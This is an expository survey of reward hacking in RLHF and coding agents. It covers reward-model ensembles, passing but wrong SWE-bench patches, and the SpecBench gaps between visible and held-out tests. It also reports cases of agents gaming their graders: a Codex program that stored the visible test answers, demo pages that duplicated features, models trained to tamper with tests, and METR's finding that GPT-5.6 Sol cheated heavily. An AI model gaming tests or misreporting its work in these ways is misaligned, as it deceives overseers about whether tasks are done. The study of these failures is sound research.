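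Suppose five reward models score two answers. The bad answer gets 2 from four of them and 7 from the fifth, which overrates it, while the decent answer gets 2.5 from all five. Averaging the scores ranks the bad answer higher, by 3 to 2.5. Taking the lowest score ranks the decent answer higher, by 2.5 to 2. A third method subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. With a multiple of one half, which worked best for Coste and colleagues, the bad answer drops to 1 and the decent answer stays at 2.5.

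With either cautious rule, performance did not decline in best-of-n sampling up to 12,500 samples, or 8.4 nats. With plain averaging, it declined when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced the decline but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without notably reducing performance. A single reward model required a penalty twenty times as strong, which clearly reduced performance.

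In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seeds, then used human preference data to build several reward models from each. All the reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary summaries, but two from different pretraining runs disagreed on the best of 16 answers more than half the time. Accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to what a reward model will select under optimization. This result counts against relying on the weak evidence Gao and colleagues had found that reward models with equal validation loss are also equally robust.

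Ensembles of reward models helped, and more varied ensembles helped more. In best-of-n sampling on summaries, selecting with a single large reward model gave a win rate of 85.3% against the starting policy, as judged by an even larger reward model. Five models that shared a pretraining run raised the win rate to 87.3%, and five from separate pretraining runs raised it to 90%.

But some exploits worked on every reward model in the ensemble. An assistant trained for helpfulness began to format about half of its answers as lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Models trained to write high-quality summaries doubled their length, while models trained for factual accuracy wrote short summaries that left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimization pushes answers so far from the training data that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

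### Errors that every grader shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much averaging can achieve. If J graders each have error variance σ², and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, the variance of the averaged error is

σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J).

If five graders' errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, averaging their scores still leaves 60% of a single grader's error variance. Adding more graders can't bring it below 50%.

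The cautious rules rely on disagreement between graders, which reveals only the errors they don't share. Suppose every grader overrates long answers by the same amount. Their scores would look the same as those of accurate graders in a world where long answers really are better. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can tell these cases apart without further assumptions, so somebody has to measure quality in another way.

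If an ensemble's errors have thin tails, there is a limit to how much best-of-n can exploit it. Apart from a constant offset, the selected answer's score overstates its quality on average by at most √(2v · ln n), where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. Going from 100 samples to 10,000 raises this limit by only 41%. However, the reward models in Gao and colleagues' experiment may not have thin-tailed errors. In their best-of-n law, the gap between proxy and gold scores contains a term βd², which grows roughly with ln n and would eventually exceed any limit proportional to √(ln n).

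### Tests of pessimistic scoring in 2026

*Pessimism* means lowering the grade wherever the grader is uncertain, and the cautious ensemble rules are one form of it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) argues for reward models that output a distribution of possible scores, so that a single model's output includes its uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to DPO, using the implicit scores of several policies.

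Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared several remedies on newer models, with an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano as the gold reward. Their own method modifies the reinforcement learning update, which makes answers that score above the average for a group of answers to the same prompt more likely and the others less likely. The method calculates how small a change in the reward model's last layer would move each answer to the other side of the average. Answers that a tiny change would move get little weight, or even the opposite update. Two of the rival methods, BSPO and AdvPO, also try to keep the policy from exploiting unreliable scores. The table gives win rates against reference answers, in percent, after training.

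| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 16 | 27 | 25 | 36 | 38 | 48 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21 | 67 | 64 | 90 | 27 | 42 |
| Ensemble of three | 6 | 60 | 38 | 82 | 38 | 47 |
| BSPO | 40 | 78 | 50 | 63 | 31 | 44 |
| AdvPO | 47 | 58 | 69 | 90 | 36 | 49 |
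| Ono and colleagues' method | 60 | 66 | 72 | 91 | 49 | 51 |

The ensemble did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all four summarization models. On the instruction-following tasks, plain reinforcement learning made the policy worse, and the ensemble prevented most of that damage but did not improve the policy. These ensembles had three small members, to keep the total size comparable with a single reward model, whereas Coste and colleagues used five members, each as large as the single model. This may explain part of the difference between the two results. Several of the results also come from a single training run.

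Ono and colleagues' method won in five of the six settings. For the smallest model it also beat ideal early stopping, because plain reinforcement learning's peak gold reward, at around 100 nats, was lower than the new method's gold reward at the end of training. But when they cut the KL penalty to a tenth of its usual weight, the gold reward collapsed under their method too. They also chose every method's settings by the gold win rate. A developer whose real target is human preference would have to pay for human ratings to do the same, so the table shows what these remedies can achieve with good tuning.

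Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tested pessimism in best-of-n on problems with known answers, so they could check the target directly. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy under selection by a reward model peaked at 79.3% and then dropped to 71.5% at 512 samples. Accuracy also rose and then fell with two small reward models from the more recent Skywork-V2 series. Yu and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features on the policy's typical answers. A large prediction error indicates an unusual answer, so they subtracted the error from the answer's score. Accuracy then peaked at 82.6% and was 81.1% at 512 samples, a fall of 1.5 points instead of 7.7.

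The remedy was less effective on a harder set of reasoning problems from outside mathematics. With the reward model alone, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. With the penalty added, it fell from a peak of 18.5% to 11.0%. Selecting by the penalty alone worked best, with accuracy falling only from 22.9% to 22.1%. On these problems, using the reward model lowered accuracy, and the penalty helped by reducing the reward model's influence.

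The penalty is also biased toward answers that resemble the policy's usual ones. In an example from Yu and colleagues, it demoted a long, wrong solution that also ignored the required answer format, and some of the improvement may come from enforcing that format. A correct answer that took an unusual approach would also lose points.

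## Code that passes its tests and is wrong

Padding an answer may raise its score from a reward model but not from a test suite, which runs the code and compares the results with known correct ones. However, the suite covers only the cases that somebody thought to write down, and a program that passes them all can still fail on others.

### How wrong code gets through

One exercise in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, print this solution by an early coding model:

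```python
def get_positive(l: list):
    return [int(item) for item in l if item > 0]
```

Suppose the test suite consists of three checks:

```python
assert get_positive([-1, 2, -4, 5]) == [2, 5]
assert get_positive([-3, -1]) == []
assert get_positive([]) == []
```

The function passes all three. But `int` cuts off everything after the decimal point, so the function turns [2.7, -1] into [2] and [0.5] into [0], and 0 isn't positive. The benchmark's original tests missed the error because they too used only whole numbers. HumanEval+, an extended version with many more tests, includes decimals and catches it.

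A patch to a larger program can also fix the reported bug and break something else. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, describe a bug in SymPy, a Python library for algebra. In one mode, SymPy failed to create a point and reported imaginary coordinates when there were none. A coding agent's patch turned off the check for imaginary coordinates in that mode. This removed the false error, but SymPy then also accepted points whose coordinates really were imaginary. The patch passed because no test in the benchmark covered that case.

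Sometimes a bug report doesn't specify the correct behaviour. Users of the plotting library Matplotlib reported a crash when they saved a figure object to a file. An agent's patch prevented the crash by discarding the canvas, the component that draws the figure, so the canvas was empty when the user reloaded the figure. The human fix kept the canvas available after loading. The report didn't mention the canvas, so Wang, Pradel and Liu couldn't decide whether the agent's patch was wrong. Someone would have to decide what the users wanted before writing a better test.

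### How often passing code is correct

Let p be the chance that a solution is correct and f the chance that a wrong solution passes the tests. Assume for now that every correct solution passes. If p is 0.3 and f is 0.1, then out of 1,000 solutions 300 are correct and pass, and 70 of the 700 wrong ones pass too. Of the 370 that pass, 300 are correct, or 81%. In general,

share of passing solutions that are correct = p / (p + (1 − p) · f).

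This is the rule from *Odds Law* for a grader that accepts all correct work. On a harder task with p = 0.05, the same tests pass 50 correct solutions and 95 wrong ones, so only 34% of the passing code is correct. The tests still catch nine out of ten wrong solutions, but there are far more wrong solutions for each correct one. To get back to 81%, the tests could let through only about 1.2% of wrong solutions, an eighth of the previous rate.

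A team may find that its tests are reliable enough for routine fixes, and then delegate harder work to the agent because checking it is quick. Most of the code that passes could then be wrong, even though nobody has weakened the tests and the agent hasn't tried to exploit them.

### Retrying until the tests pass

A common way to use tests is to let a model retry until a solution passes. Each attempt is either correct and passes, with probability p, wrong and passes, with probability (1 − p) · f, or fails, and the model tries again. Retrying doesn't change the odds between the first two outcomes, so the formula also gives the chance that the first solution to pass is correct, however many attempts the model gets.

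At p = 0.05 and f = 0.1, unlimited retries raise the chance of a correct solution from 5% to a ceiling of 34%. The other 66% of the time, the programmer receives wrong code that has passed its tests. A stronger model that is right 40% of the time on its first attempt would do better without any tests. Stroebl and colleagues state the general limit that a weak model cannot match a strong one by retrying if the strong model's first attempt is correct more often than the weak model's passing solutions are.

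Stroebl and colleagues checked this on HumanEval and MBPP, another set of simple programming tasks, using the original tests as the grader and the extended tests as the gold reward. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong solutions among those that passed, and the weakest models could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and write fragile code. The formula predicts the same pattern from a low p alone, even if every model's mistakes are equally hard to detect. Poor tests for some tasks caused much of the effect. On 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks, more than a tenth of the passing solutions were wrong.

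Real workloads mix easy and hard tasks, which makes each retry less reliable than the one before. Stroebl and colleagues modelled this with figures from Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They treat 58% of tasks as easy, which Llama solves 87% of the time, and the rest as hard, which it solves 13% of the time. The tests accept a quarter of wrong solutions. For 1,000 tasks, these figures give the following results.

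| Attempt | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Tasks left without a passing solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 559 | 110 | 331 |
| 2 | 85 | 61 | 184 |
| 3 | 28 | 39 | 117 |
| 4 | 16 | 25 | 76 |

When the number of attempts goes from one to unlimited, the pass rate rises from 67% to 100%, but the share of tasks with a correct solution rises only from 56% to 72%. The share with a wrong solution that passes the tests rises from 11% to 28%. Nearly all the easy tasks are finished after two attempts, and most of the solutions the tests accept from the third attempt on are wrong.

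Whether the programmer is better off depends on how much a wrong solution harms her. If it does as much harm as a correct one does good, she should stop after two attempts. When Stroebl and colleagues assumed it did four times as much harm, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they tested, and when they assumed enough harm, it was zero. The share of wrong solutions rose faster for some models than for others. It rose slowly for Code Llama, so many more attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm.

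These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier and tests written by people. Coding agents now often write their own tests, and *SWEPatchTest* (2026) examines how well those tests separate correct patches from wrong ones.

### Rechecking the patches that passed SWE-bench

SWE-bench, the most widely used source of evidence on this problem, takes its tasks from bug reports in 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, but not the tests. The benchmark runs the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the bug. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix, and others check that existing features still work. SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software developers reviewed by hand.

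*What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an early manual review of 251 patches from an agent based on GPT-4, which found that 12.75% were wrong but passed their tests. Later studies covered more agents and relied more on automation.

Wang, Pradel and Liu studied 877 patches that three tools had written and that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. They first ran each project's complete test suite, whereas the benchmark runs only some of the test files. This exposed 68 wrong patches, or 7.8%. They then had a language model write tests that would pass on the tool's patch and fail on the human fix, or the reverse. These tests revealed different behaviour in 29.6% of the patches. A difference isn't always a mistake, so they inspected 77 of these patches by hand and judged 22 wrong and 4 correct. For the other 51, the bug report was too vague to decide.

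From this they estimate that 11% of passing patches are wrong, which inflates the tools' scores by just over six percentage points. The estimate counts every undecided patch as correct. Counting them all as wrong would raise it to about 31%, so much of the uncertainty comes from unclear bug reports and not from missing tests. Half of the 22 wrong patches broke something that had worked before, and 6 fixed the bug only partly. In 21 of the 77 cases, the behaviour differed because the agent made a change that the human developer hadn't, while in only 4 it differed because the agent left something out.

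In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write additional tests, and two of the researchers reviewed each case in which an agent's patch and the human fix behaved differently. In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing data. The original test left gaps in both inputs, and a patch that passed it gave an error when only one input had a gap. The extra tests revealed weak test suites in 23 of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, another subset, and in 26 of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified.

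On these tasks, 28.4% and 15.7% of the passing patches were wrong. Yu, Zhu and colleagues calculated those figures only for tasks they already knew had weak tests, so the percentages don't apply to the benchmarks as a whole. The effect on overall scores was small. The best agent on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, and part of that drop may come from a separate fix to the program that reads the test results, which had counted some failing patches as passes.

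Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched more aggressively for weaknesses in the tests. They had a language model add a subtle fault to the human fix that the existing tests missed, then write new tests to catch it. With the new tests, the top agent on SWE-bench Verified dropped from first place to fifth, and its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

| Study | Passing patches examined | Wrong patches |
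|---|---|---|
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, complete project tests | 877, by three tools | 68 (7.8%) |
| Wang, Pradel and Liu, with new tests and inspection | 877, by three tools | about 11%, estimated from a sample |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Lite | 599, on 23 tasks with weak tests | 170 (28.4%) |
| *UTBoost*, SWE-bench Verified | 584, on 26 tasks with weak tests | 92 (15.7%) |
| *SWE-ABS*, SWE-bench Verified | 11,041, by 30 agents | 2,184 (19.8%) |

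The last figure depends on whether the new tests are fair. Tests based on the human fix may reject a patch that solves the problem differently. Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to prevent this. They had a language model loosen tests tied to the human fix's details, and had three models vote on whether each altered fix was wrong. How strict the tests should be is still partly a matter of judgement. In one task, 25 patches failed the new tests because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies it in another form, such as a number.

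### What maintainers reject

In March 2026, METR published a review of 296 AI-written patches that used a stricter standard than these studies, asking whether a project's maintainers would accept each patch. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed AI and human patches without being told which were which. On average, their acceptance rate for the AI patches was 24 percentage points below the patches' test pass rate, after an adjustment for how strictly they judged human fixes. Without that adjustment, the gap was 35 points.

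The maintainers rejected some patches for functional failures like those in the studies above, and others mainly because they were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Test suites don't measure code quality, so they can correctly pass a patch that a maintainer would reject. METR's finding that maintainers would reject roughly half of the passing patches therefore doesn't mean that half of those patches malfunction.

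The mix of reasons also varied between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a much higher pass rate than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but it also produced many more passing patches that didn't fix the bug. The main change with the next model, Claude 4 Opus, was that fewer patches failed the tests and more had quality as their only fault. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved the quality.

The maintainers' strictness doesn't explain the whole gap. When METR counted as a pass every patch that the maintainers rated more than 80% of the way to acceptable, the models still scored about half as high as they did on the tests. Based on the tests, Claude 4.5 Sonnet could succeed half the time on tasks that take a person about 50 minutes. Based on the maintainers' ratings, that length was about 8 minutes, though METR warns that these estimates extrapolate beyond most of the data.

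The agents, all from 2024 and 2025, had no chance to revise their patches, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The maintainers also worked without the automated checks they would normally run on a new patch.

### Tests that reject correct work

Tests can also reject correct code. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers reviewed 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details that the task description didn't. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name the description never mentioned, so a working solution that used another name failed. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out.

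OpenAI chose these tasks because models struggled with them, so the 59.4% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. But the flawed ones make up about 16% of all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, more than the 5% to 10% that Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates are flawed.

A model can pass tests like these through memory rather than skill. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, and the model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's later release notes. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer and harder benchmark.

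In July 2026 it withdrew that recommendation. Frontier models' scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports an audit of those tasks, in which an automated filter flagged 286 as possibly flawed. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, found 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. A second review, in which five engineers examined each flagged task, found 249 broken, or 34.1%. The problems included overly strict tests, descriptions that omitted requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that let incomplete fixes pass.

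The engineers named weak tests as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1%. But *SWE-ABS* strengthened the tests for about half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified and a similar share of a sample from SWE-bench Pro. These figures count different things, since a task can have a gap in its tests without a reviewer calling it broken. But missing tests are also hard to notice by reading. The 26 weak test suites that Yu, Zhu and colleagues found had all passed the manual check that produced SWE-bench Verified.

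Wrongful rejections lower a benchmark score and wrongful passes raise it, so the two errors may partly cancel out in the total. They don't cancel out for someone relying on a pass. If c is the chance that a correct solution passes, the formula becomes

share of passing solutions that are correct = p · c / (p · c + (1 − p) · f).

If 30% of solutions are correct (p = 0.3) and 10% of wrong solutions pass the tests (f = 0.1), wrongly rejecting half of the correct solutions lowers the share of passing solutions that are correct from 81% to 68%. Only when f is zero, as with a sound proof checker, do wrongful rejections leave that share unchanged and merely increase the number of attempts needed.

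### Whether optimization makes the errors worse

These studies mostly measure how often the grader is wrong, and that alone doesn't show that optimization exploits its errors. The agents couldn't see the tests, so most of the bad patches that passed were probably ordinary mistakes that the tests missed. Developers compare and tune their agents by SWE-bench scores, which applies some optimization pressure, but none of the studies varied that pressure.

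The premise that optimization finds the grader's errors is about f, the chance that a wrong solution passes. The share of passing patches that are wrong also depends on p, the chance that a solution is correct, so growth in that share would be ambiguous evidence for the premise. If agents improve from p = 0.3 to p = 0.7 while f stays at 10%, the share falls from 19% to 4%.

Wang, Pradel and Liu's counts give a rough value of f if we treat every patch that failed the benchmark as wrong and use the complete project tests to find wrong patches among those that passed. For the lowest-scoring tool, 19 of 254 wrong patches passed (7%), compared with 23 of 222 (10%) for the middle tool and 26 of 215 (12%) for the best. The numbers are too small to establish a trend. Even a clear trend would have an innocent explanation, since a more capable programmer makes fewer obvious mistakes and the rest are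 harder for any test to catch.

METR's data cover a longer period, from mid-2024 to late 2025. The maintainers' acceptance rate grew about 10 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, so the gap seemed to widen. But the result is statistically weak. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4 points a year, with a standard error of 12. To find out whether optimization itself raises f, an experimenter would have to vary how hard the same agent tries to pass a set of tests, then judge the results with other tests it never sees.

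## Coding agents that optimize against visible tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) wrote two sets of tests for each of the 30 programs in *SpecBench*, ranging from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. Coding agents received a written specification, some starter code and the visible tests, which they could use to check each round of changes. The researchers kept the other set for the final evaluation.

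The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine features. In the database task, for example, separate visible tests cover joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups, while a held-out test does all three in one query. One agent wrote separate code for each command. Every command worked alone, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that a join had added. The program passed all the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. Zhao and colleagues measure

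gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate,

which is 65 points here. They call it the "reward hacking gap", on the grounds that the specification already requires the combinations, so a program that meets it would pass both sets. A reference solution for each task does so.

The agents included OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and an open-source agent that ran several other models. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but results on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code had average gaps of 43 to 48 points between the visible and held-out tests.

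### Program size and model strength

The largest gaps grew with program size, measured by the lines of code in the reference solution. The 90th percentile gap, which one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, or about 50 points between the smallest task (1,500 lines) and the largest (110,000). But size explains only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), so it predicts the gap for any single run poorly.

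Zhao and colleagues attribute the trend to the growing number of ways features can interact. The large programs also had far fewer visible tests for their size.

| Lines in the reference solution | Tasks | Average lines | Average visible tests | Lines per visible test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 9 | 5,100 | 53 | 96 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 | 13 | 13,800 | 66 | 209 |
| Over 25,000 | 8 | 45,600 | 54 | 844 |

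Each test in the largest group had to cover nearly nine times as much code as one in the smallest. The trend therefore describes programs whose code grows faster than their number of tests, as in Wang and Huang's argument about coverage. It doesn't show whether the gap would still grow if developers wrote tests in proportion to the code.

Stronger models had smaller gaps, although even the best had one. This seems to conflict with the premise that stronger optimization finds more of a grader's errors, because a stronger model should also be better at finding them. However, Zhao and colleagues measured general strength with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 that is a poor measure of the ability to build large programs. When they divided the models by SWE-bench score instead, the stronger group again produced more genuine solutions. The models in both comparisons also differ in their training,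 so neither comparison isolates the effect of capability.

### Whether more search closes the gap

SpecBench comes closest to varying only optimization pressure when the same agent gets more rounds to revise its program. Zhao and colleagues organized these rounds in three ways. The first revises a single program repeatedly, the second does the same but keeps the version that scores best on the visible tests, and the third, called AIDE, branches from the best-scoring version to try several changes.

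More rounds didn't reliably close the gap under any of them. Codex and Claude Code started with smaller gaps, but these widened clearly in later rounds. The 90th-percentile gap stayed high and often rose. The typical gap changed less from round to round when the agent kept its best version so far.

Detecting a reversal, in which the held-out pass rate falls as the visible pass rate rises, requires tracking the held-out rate itself and not just the gap between the two. A wider gap may reflect only a shortfall, in which the held-out rate improves less than the visible rate. For example, the visible rate might rise from 40% to 98% while the held-out rate rises from 38% to 60%. A program that fails every test has no gap, as happened in some failed attempts at the C compiler task.

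In one run on the compiler task, Codex first wrote a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. It later wrote a program that stored the answers to the visible tests and compiled nothing, which passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. AIDE chose the second program because it compared only visible scores.

The same team had earlier asked agents to speed up 43 GPU kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. The agents could measure each kernel's speed on its own, while the researchers also measured how fast a whole model trained with the new kernel in place. The share of tasks in which only the kernel's own speed improved rose from 26.4% after 10 steps to 57.8% after 100. Some of these cases may not involve gaming the speed test. If a kernel accounts for 1% of training time, doubling its speed saves only 0.5%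 of the total, which is easy to lose in measurement noise.

Cole, Dimakis and colleagues (2026), in *OWE-Bench*, found clearer gains from giving agents more time. In the benchmark's 26 engineering tasks, which include speeding up databases and designing an aircraft, agents could develop their solutions on provided cases but not on hidden ones. All six models tested under different time limits scored higher on the hidden cases when they had more time. For the two GPT models, each doubling of the limit added about 5 points. But across all fourteen models in the study, final solutions still scored 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones.

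Cole and colleagues also found that choosing the one of eight attempts that scored highest on the visible tests raised the hidden-test score by 6.4 points over a random choice, about half the gain a perfect choice would have produced. On software tasks, the gain was only a third of what was possible, partly because one in seven software attempts passed every visible test but scored zero on the hidden tests.

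Reversals occur outside SpecBench too. In *AgentSWE* (2026), coding agents build and improve other AI agents. Two DeepSeek models tailored the agents they built to the visible task types. Scores on the visible cases rose by 8.1 points for one model and 59.4 for the other, but scores on the held-out cases fell by about 15 points for each.

More rounds of revision are also useless when the visible tests reveal no failure. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes 55 cases in which a model's code passed every visible test, so the model revised nothing. Five of those programs failed the hidden tests.

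### Adding tests that combine features

The natural remedy is to show the agent better tests. Zhao and colleagues did this by expanding the visible suite with tests that combine features. In a further version, they made these added tests about as hard as the held-out tests. They left the held-out suite unchanged.

On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9. On the C compiler task, it grew by 25 points, and on several other tasks it hardly changed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the new tests helped where the agent could already write the code but had no signal that anything was missing. They think the agent struggled on the compiler to satisfy many conflicting demands on closely connected parts of the program.

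Both striking results warrant caution. The database task has only 11 held-out tests, so a 26-point fall is about three tests. AIDE's gaps on the compiler task ranged from 0 to 99 points across runs, so a 25-point change could be chance unless it is an average over many runs. The added tests also resemble the held-out ones, so both suites may miss the same bugs, which would make the improvement on the database task look larger than it is.

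The match between visible and hidden cases mattered in OWE-Bench too. On five of the nine tasks where Cole and colleagues drew the provided cases the same way as the hidden ones, the gap was at most 3.1 points. On two tasks where the hidden cases came from different machines or regions, it was 67 to 70 points. Visible cases that better match the hidden ones can therefore greatly shrink the gap, at least when developers know what the program will face.

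Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler under human supervision. Its developer relied on more than 900 test programs for GCC, an established compiler, and the new compiler passed them all. On SpecBench's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. This gap was 14.5 points, compared with a median of 55 for AIDE's agents. Nearly all its failures came from accepting invalid programs, such as one that passes three values to a function that takes two. The GCC suite checks that valid programs run correctly, so the developer could pass it without working on rejecting invalid ones.

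This comparison favors the larger suite, because 150 of SpecBench's 299 held-out compiler tests came from the GCC suite itself. It also shows that the held-out tests cover more than combinations of visible features. Rejecting invalid programs is part of the C language, but an agent that worked only from the visible tests could easily overlook it.

### Inability and reward hacking

The database program with the failing joins and the compiler that memorized its answers both have large gaps, but for different reasons. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the database agent wasn't deliberately cheating. It built each part separately and never built the structure to connect them. An agent that can't design a coherent database would produce the same score.

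Both programs are false positives for a programmer who relies on the visible tests, but the cause affects what will happen as models improve. Better models should shrink the gap without any change to the tests if most of it comes from inability, but they might find more ways to pass without solving the task if it comes from optimizing against the tests.

Deliberate exploits appear to account for little of the gap. Zhao and colleagues inspected a sample of programs and found few exploits but many failures to combine features or handle unusual cases. In OWE-Bench, Cole and colleagues found attempted exploits in 38 of 2,912 trials, or 1.3%. Even if every attempt had produced the largest possible gap, they would explain less than 2 of the 18 points.

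Agents also submit wrong code when they have no visible tests to exploit. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the agent's earlier code. The agents wrote their own tests, stopped once these passed, and often missed mistakes that the hidden tests caught. Models asked whether a finished piece of code was correct were right only 53% of the time. Telling agents that verification had failed and giving them one chance to repair the code raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. The external grader's verdict improved the agents' work, but it also led them to break tests in more of the chains.

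However, the argument against automated graders doesn't require deliberate cheating, because selecting code that passes visible tests also favours code that happens to fit those tests. *AgentSWE* found such fitting in 14 of 25 runs in which agents optimized an existing agent, a much higher rate than that of attempted exploits in OWE-Bench. To measure how much this fitting hurts performance, an experimenter would have to give the same agent the same task with and without the visible tests, then compare the results by a gold reward. If the agent did better without the tests, optimization against them would be the cause, since inability alone would not produce that improvement.

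### Experiments that separate the causes

Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026), in *Building to the Test*, come close to this comparison. They asked GitHub's Copilot agent, running either Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable library. With each model, the agent made three attempts without tests and six with access to 222 tests, which ran on a demonstration page. The agent could see the tests' names and whether they passed, but not their code.

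Without the tests, both versions built real but incomplete libraries that passed between 148 and 189 tests. In the 11 runs where the agent used the tests, it passed 221 or 222. But in 7 of those runs, the demonstration page contained its own copy of at least one major feature, and the library's version was unused or missing. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling code in the libraries. In one affected run, all 29 tests for resizing columns still passed, while the same change broke 12 in an unaffected run.

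The agents had built real libraries when no tests were available, so they probably didn't omit the missing libraries because they were unable to build them. The tests also helped. Under a prompt that described them as an aid and not the goal, Claude passed all 222 in all three runs, compared with at most 189 without the tests, and its demonstration pages used the library for every major feature that Ma and colleagues checked. But even under that prompt, it stopped writing its own tests and left out the file needed to publish the library, which it had included in every run without the tests. This matches Holmstrom and Milgrom's prediction that effort moves away from unmeasured work, though three runs per condition are few.

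Another approach is to remove any honest way of passing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters existing coding tasks so that the tests contradict the written instructions. An agent that follows the instructions must fail, so the pass rate measures how often it takes a shortcut. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) instead plants known loopholes in a task and automatically records when an agent uses one. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) does the same for command-line tasks. These methods can show that an agent is willing to exploit a grader, but they don't measure how much of the gap on ordinary tasks comes from exploitation.

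*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of training directly. Models had to combine given numbers to reach a target, but could also earn the reward by tampering with the problem or its test. Because the arithmetic is easy to check, the researchers knew exactly which passes were false. They trained eight models by reinforcement learning on the same imperfect grader. Two learned to cheat, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

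They then trained the six honest models further on worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating, and repeated the reinforcement learning. Several models now learned to cheat, and one did so in 96% of its final answers, but Llama 3.1 8B still hardly ever cheated. Optimization can therefore raise the false-positive rate of a fixed grader, but this depends heavily on what the model has already learned.

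### METR's measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Cheating can also make it impossible to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate this for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

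METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using methods the task forbids. It detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored the cheating attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
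| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range the tasks can measure |

Each of these rules affects the estimate. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure can understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such attempts left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

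METR considers none of the three figures robust. It concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results that OpenAI had shared, that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

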